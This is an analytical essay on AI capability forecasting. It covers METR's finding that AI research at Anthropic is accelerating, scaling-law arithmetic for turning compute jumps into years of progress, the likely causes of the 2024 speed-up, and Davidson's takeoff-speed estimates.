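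Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment more than METR thinks ideal. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It also contradicted its host, Anthropic, concluding that the company's public risk report of August understated how much progress was accelerating.

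The result also surprised people who knew the subject well. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In August, even the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project had put the chance of a pace this fast at less than 4%. METR's surprise makes it less likely that its expectations biased the estimate, though the estimate could still be wrong.

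### A change of slope, or a jump that has finished?

Estimates of the speed-up depend heavily on when the analyst assumes the faster trend began. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an earlier analysis of Mythos Preview's score, gives a speed-up of either 1.86 or 4.28, depending on the start date. Based on public models alone, one can also argue that capability jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise improved at its old pace. Mowshowitz accepts that this was a valid reading, but he thinks the unreleased models rule it out because they continue on a steeper trend.

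Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman point out in Scheme that METR's findings fit two explanations equally well. AI may have sped up research once, by a fixed amount, or each gain may be speeding up the next. In the first case, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old rate, or about 30 points on Anthropic's index. In the second, the AI Futures Project's model gives four to five years of progress in 2027, or 60 to 75 points. The two should therefore be easy to tell apart by the end of that year.

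The evidence for a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that improves AI, is mostly indirect so far. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, having changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment. In the estimates from the last section, however, this feedback is too weak for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Those estimates cover the period since coding agents appeared, and the feedback may have strengthened with the newest models.

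The record for AI research labour is better described as a change in growth rate than as a sudden jump. Code per engineer began rising in 2025 and rose faster in 2026. Within months, OpenAI's agents went from running fewer hours than its staff worked to running three times as many. Anthropic's models have probably been improving faster too, though this speedup is much smaller than the increase in any count of activity.

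No independent series shows whether the same is true elsewhere, or whether it will last. METR's assessment covers one company up to one date. Anthropic plans to update its automation index regularly, but its own model does the rating, and OpenAI's figures for running time and experiments can't be compared with it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators much the same access to its systems and data as its employees have. If the evaluators repeat METR's measurement every few months, and other laboratories allow the same, forecasters could track this input nearly as closely as they now track chip sales.

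## If an input jumps, does capability jump?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, so capability can speed up without a sudden jump in compute. If compute did jump, the effect on capability would depend on how many times larger the training run became. The number of operations added hardly matters by itself.

Scaling laws, the formulas that researchers fit to training runs of different sizes, explain why. They predict a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. A simple version is:

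loss = floor + A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, A and α are constants, and the floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the rest of the loss by 10^(−α), whatever C was. If α is 0.05, that part falls by 11% between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations and by another 11% between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, though the second improvement takes ten times as many extra operations. An additional 10²⁵ operations would have made GPT-3's training run more than 30 times larger, but Grok 4's only 2% larger.

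Loss isn't the same as ability, but broad measures of ability behave similarly. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has recently risen by a fairly steady number of points a year, while compute and algorithmic efficiency have multiplied. So each multiplication seems to add a roughly fixed number of points. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, compares the index with IQ, because a statistical model's assumptions determine the spacing of the scores. The essay is right that equal gains in points needn't be equally important, so years of progress are the safer unit.

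### Converting a step into years

By the measure introduced earlier, a k-fold step in an input that normally grows g-fold a year is worth ln k ÷ ln g years of progress. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so a tenfold step is worth 1.4 years of progress.

That is how far training compute gets ahead of its own trend. Capability gets less far ahead, because better algorithms also contribute to a normal year's progress. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold, and the same step is worth only 0.85 years. The points below assume that the index normally rises by 15 a year:

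| | Tenfold step | Hundredfold step |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute alone (×5 a year) | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| Algorithms improve ×3 a year (×15 in all) | 0.85 years, 13 points | 1.7 years, 26 points |
| Algorithms improve ×10 a year (×50 in all) | 0.59 years, 9 points | 1.2 years, 18 points |

The last row uses the highest of the earlier estimates of software progress. A jump in compute saves less time when algorithms improve faster, because the trend would have reached the same level sooner.

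The conversion assumes that training compute and algorithmic efficiency are interchangeable, that together they account for the whole rise in the index, and that today's algorithms work as well in a much larger training run. Cunningham and colleagues' figures provide a rough check. If tripling software efficiency adds about 7 points, a tenfold gain would add about 15, close to the 13 in the table.

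GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by less than the conversion predicts. It came out two years after GPT-4 and used 6 to 29 times as much compute, based on Epoch AI's assumptions about its chips and training time. With two years of better algorithms included, the conversion predicts a gain of 22 to 30 points. On Epoch AI's scores, the actual gain was 11 points, from 126.2 to 137.6.

This is probably because GPT-4.5 was not trained to work through a problem at length before answering, as reasoning models are. The record for models without this training has risen by only 6 points a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points. That fits GPT-4.5 much better, although GPT-4.5 is itself one of the models that set the slower trend. The 13-point estimate therefore depends on a developer being able to scale up reasoning training along with everything else. A company that suddenly made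 only its pre-training run ten times larger should probably expect a smaller gain.

### What the main shocks would add

Applied to the shocks from earlier sections, with algorithms tripling in efficiency each year, the conversion gives:

| Shock | Size of the step | Progress gained | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run takes ten times its usual share of the world's chips | ×10 | 0.85 years | 13 |
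| The five largest developers pool their chips | ×3.5 | 0.46 years | 7 |
| A national project finishes its run at the end of 2027 | ×7 to ×13 | 0.7–1.0 years | 11–15 |

The national project would be a smaller jump if the largest training run would otherwise have grown fivefold a year instead of fourfold. So even this project, which people compare with the atomic bomb, would bring capability forward by a year or less.

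Research speed works differently. Suppose AI doubles the pace at which algorithms improve, so that their efficiency grows ninefold a year instead of threefold. Nothing jumps on the first day. But effective compute now grows 45-fold a year instead of 15-fold, and the index rises by 21 points a year instead of 15. Here are the total points gained, compared with a tenfold step in compute:

| | At once | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
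|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Tenfold step in compute | 13 | 28 | 43 | 58 |
| Research twice as fast | 0 | 21 | 42 | 63 |

If research speed doubles and stays doubled, the gain overtakes the tenfold step after a little over two years, and the gap then keeps widening. The gain is much smaller if the speedup doesn't last. In the earlier example, research effort doubled once and then grew at its old rate, which left software 2.3 times better than its old trend. That equals only 0.3 years of overall progress, or about 5 points.

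Capability growth can also slow. *METR Time Horizons* describes the view that progress has come largely from companies buying more chips. Continuing at that pace after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars, so growth in both compute and capability would slow. If training compute only doubled each year while algorithmic efficiency still tripled, the index would rise by about 10 points a year. The slowdown would be greater if fewer chips also meant fewer experiments and slower progress in algorithms.

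A single new model seldom shows whether an input has jumped once or begun growing faster. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the line through its earlier models. On the conversion used here, 2.9 times the expected compute would be enough to produce that gap. Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was one data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain.

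*Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Mythos took around 10²⁷ operations to train. If Epoch AI's speculative figure for Claude Opus 4 is right, fivefold growth would have brought Anthropic to about 6×10²⁶ operations by then. Mythos would have had 1.6 times the expected compute, which would account for 2.6 points, less than half the gap. Both compute figures are guesses, but they are consistent with Anthropic's explanation that its researchers had made advances.

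### Why less than a year of progress can matter

None of these shocks comes close to the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. That would take a nearly ten-million-fold jump in training compute, or almost 600-billion-fold (15¹⁰) if the trend also includes better algorithms.

Davidson nevertheless gave about a 6% chance to a jump of more than ten years of progress somewhere around human-level AI. No plausible purchase of chips could produce such a jump, so it would have to come from how inputs translate into capability, for example through a new kind of algorithm.

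A capability jump equal to only a short period of progress on trend can still have large effects, because AI now improves so much in a year. On Epoch AI's scores, 12.5 points separate GPT-5, released in August 2025, from Claude Fable 5, released ten months later. A tenfold step in compute would bring a change of about that size all at once. Even if capability scales smoothly with compute, companies that write security patches and regulators that need months to draft a rule can't work ten times as fast to keep up.

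Some uses of AI also require reliability above a threshold. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes the whole job 13% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it finishes 61% of the time. Many businesses would use the system after this modest gain in reliability, though nobody would have trusted it with the job before.

Trend-years also compare a new model with past ones, whereas a company or government may care more about its rivals. If one developer gains 0.85 years and the others gain nothing, it has a ten-month lead. The importance of that lead depends on what AI can do at the time. A ten-month lead in chatbots mainly brings in customers, but the same lead in systems that can break into computer networks could matter to national security.

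### What spreads a shock over time

A developer that gets ten times as many chips still has to wait months for a better model, because training takes that long. The algorithms are also partly fixed when training begins, which limits the gain from training for longer. If a developer trains for twelve months instead of four, it gets three times the compute, but its algorithms are eight months older than usual when the model is ready. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the developer misses a 2.1-fold improvement, so the net gain is only 1.4-fold. Developers can recover some of the loss by adding new methods during post-training.

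Test runs divide a large step into smaller ones. With the two test runs described earlier, the national project would gain about 13 points every 100 days instead of all 38 at the end. That is still about three times the usual pace, but people working on the project would see much of the gain coming.

The need for more data can further delay a jump in capability. Developers usually increase model size and the amount of training data together, and the compute needed is roughly proportional to the product of the two. A tenfold increase in compute therefore requires about three times as much data, and a hundredfold increase requires about ten times as much. Davidson noted that many other inputs were already doubling every one to three years, but the amount of high-quality data was not. Whether data delays a jump depends on how quickly developers can collect or generate more of it. They face the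 same problem with the practice tasks needed for reinforcement learning.

A company that releases each intermediate model gives people time to adapt, while one that holds back several and then releases the best turns steady internal progress into a jump for everyone else. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models whose training ended in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. At METR's estimate of 29 points a year, three months of progress is about 7 points. If Anthropic released only the last of the three, the public would get those 7 points at once. The company's own researchers can use the models before release, so any effect on the speed of research begins months before outsiders see them.

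### What makes shocks arrive together

Gains from separate steps add up. A tenfold rise in one run's share of the world's chips adds 13 points, a doubling of the world's chips adds 4, and a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds 4. The largest jump is about 20 points if all three happen in the same year, and 13 if they happen in different years.

Inputs are more likely to jump together than they would be if they were unrelated, because a striking demonstration gives investors a reason to buy chips, developers a reason to attempt a larger run and researchers a reason to move into the field. In his simulations, Davidson assumed that investments in different parts of AI were strongly correlated, so when spending on software research grew quickly, spending on hardware research usually did too. He later thought he had made the correlations too strong, which would make the fastest and slowest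 outcomes look more likely than they are. Some correlation seems hard to avoid, since the same few companies make most of these decisions.

Capability gains can also attract more investment. Suppose each year of progress ahead of trend leads investors to fund inputs worth another 0.3 years. An initial jump of one year then grows to 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + …, or about 1.4 years. These additions arrive at different times, because some of the money has to wait for new chip factories. The quickest response is to give the next training run a larger share of the chips already in use, so feedback is most likely to make a jump steeper when that share can still rise a lot. When it can't, feedback mostly changes the rate of progress after the jump.

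### What caused the speed-up of 2024?

Only one acceleration in capability since ChatGPT has shown up on several measures, and it allows a partial test of this question. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the increase in pace at 90%. It also reports a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time.

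Training compute grew too slowly to explain the faster capability gains by itself. The timing makes spending a possible cause, since Nvidia's AI sales quadrupled in 2023 and models trained on those chips would have begun to appear in 2024, but the extra chips didn't go into much larger training runs. For compute alone to raise the pace from 8 to 15 points a year, effective compute would have had to grow 160-fold a year instead of 15-fold. Even with algorithms tripling in efficiency each year, that would require training compute to grow more than 50-fold a year. The compute used in the largest training run grew about fourfold a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4.

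New training methods explain more. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then, the ECI record has risen by 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four measures, then checked how well each curve predicted later models' results. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so they brought both a jump in capability and faster growth. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

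The fourth measure, an index built from a benchmark called WeirdML V2, didn't speed up at all. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't concentrated their reinforcement learning on that setting. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. If larger training runs had caused the speed-up, one would expect it to show up more evenly. (The WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before reasoning training, so a modest acceleration could be hidden.)

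GPT-5 is the clearest single example. It scored 12.4 points higher than GPT-4.5, released less than six months earlier. GPT-5 very probably used less training compute, so a larger training run can't explain the gain.

The dates don't fit neatly, however. The ECI sped up five months before the first reasoning models came out. Epoch AI's table of scores shows that models without reasoning training had begun to improve faster too:

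| Record for models without reasoning training | First score | Last score | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to April 2024 | 126.2 | 127.6 | 1.3 points |
| April 2024 to February 2025 | 127.6 | 137.6 | 11.3 points |

For a year after GPT-4 came out, hardly any model beat it, so part of the apparent speed-up in April 2024 is the end of a lull. The average of 6 points a year for these models combines a year of near standstill with almost a year of fast progress. One possible explanation is that GPT-4 was so far ahead that its rivals needed a year to catch up. Another is that developers were already using better post-training methods in ordinary models. Epoch AI says the two groups can't be cleanly separated, because more reinforcement learning, more computation when answering and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months.

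The timing doesn't show which cause mattered most. The two estimates of when progress sped up are six months apart, and models reach the public months after developers settle on a training method. A statistical fit with one break also gives a single date even if the change was gradual, a limitation that Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges. A cause in 2023 that took a year to have an effect would be hard to distinguish from an immediate cause in 2024.

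The chip boom would also have been hard to see in the scores. Chip sales in 2023 rose to about 2.4 times what later growth rates would have produced. If all of that increase had gone into the largest training run, it would have added about a third of a year of progress, or less than 3 points at the old pace. The 90% range for the score of GPT-4 Turbo, which held the record in April 2024 among models without reasoning training, is almost 6 points wide. The lack of a visible jump is therefore weak evidence about whether money matters.

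Spending may well have helped indirectly. The new chips let laboratories run many more experiments, some of which may have produced the reasoning methods. Once the methods worked, developers could increase post-training compute very quickly because it had been such a small part of the total. Part of the faster trend since 2024 may come from this rapid increase. If so, progress could slow once post-training is as expensive as pre-training, unless another source of progress, such as AI's own contribution to research, has taken over by then.

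### How fast could takeoff be?

Davidson ran 10,000 simulations of takeoff, from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them, then adjusted the results by his own judgment:

| Chance that takeoff is at least this fast | Simulations | Davidson's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
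| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

His own estimates of takeoff length are more spread out than the simulation results, in both directions. He added about ten percentage points to the chance that takeoff lasts less than a year, mostly because capability might jump as inputs grow, which the simulations leave out. He also made takeoff about 30% longer in general, to allow time to gather data, put AI to use and move people to new work.

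*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives about a 25% chance of a takeoff in under a year. Its probabilities, described as "very much in flux", depend heavily on how hard it is to build AI that can do everything. The median estimate was that this would take 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. If the median were 10³¹, the chance of a takeoff in under a year would be about 40%. If such AI is easier to build, developers have less progress to make, and they would get there while the largest run still used a small share of the world's chips.

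A sudden increase in the size of one run can make takeoff very fast only under that combination: a gap of about two orders of magnitude or less, and enough headroom to cover it. The earlier estimates put headroom in September 2026 at between 14-fold and 90-fold. Here is how long it would take to cover gaps of different sizes if effective compute otherwise kept growing 15-fold a year, not counting the training time of the larger run:

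| Gap in effective compute | No step | After a 14-fold step | After a 90-fold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×10 | 0.85 years | none left | none left |
| ×100 | 1.7 years | 0.7 years | about two weeks |
| ×10,000 (Davidson's best guess) | 3.4 years | 2.4 years | 1.7 years |
| ×100 million | 6.8 years | 5.8 years | 5.1 years |

One exceptionally large run could close nearly all of a hundredfold gap. But if the gap matches Davidson's best guess, closing it would take well over a year of further progress even after using all the headroom.

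The evidence on the size of the gap is thin and conflicting. Comparisons of brain size and ability among people, and between people and chimpanzees, suggested about two orders of magnitude. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cover the gap, which suggested about five orders of magnitude. The gap could be larger still if AI can learn a fifth of all tasks from short exercises but needs months-long ones to learn the rest. The brain comparisons also treat intelligence as a single scale, whereas AI can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. A gap of two orders of magnitude is therefore possible but not the most likely case.

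Takeoff can be fast even if no input jumps. In his simplest model, Davidson expected human investment alone to increase effective compute by about half an order of magnitude a year, which would cover a 10,000-fold gap in about eight years. Effective compute now grows 15-fold a year, or nearly 1.2 orders of magnitude, which would cover the same gap in 3.4 years even if AI didn't speed up research any further.

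Growth in his simulations also becomes much faster near the end. Ten years before AI can automate everything, the median doubling time is 2.9 years for software efficiency and 3.1 years for computation per dollar. Two years before, both are 1.2 years. In the last year they are 0.2 and 0.3 years, which would multiply software efficiency by 32 and computation per dollar by 10 if those rates held for a full year. Extending the trend from ten years out would underestimate that year's combined growth by a factor of more than 100, even though no input in the model jumped.
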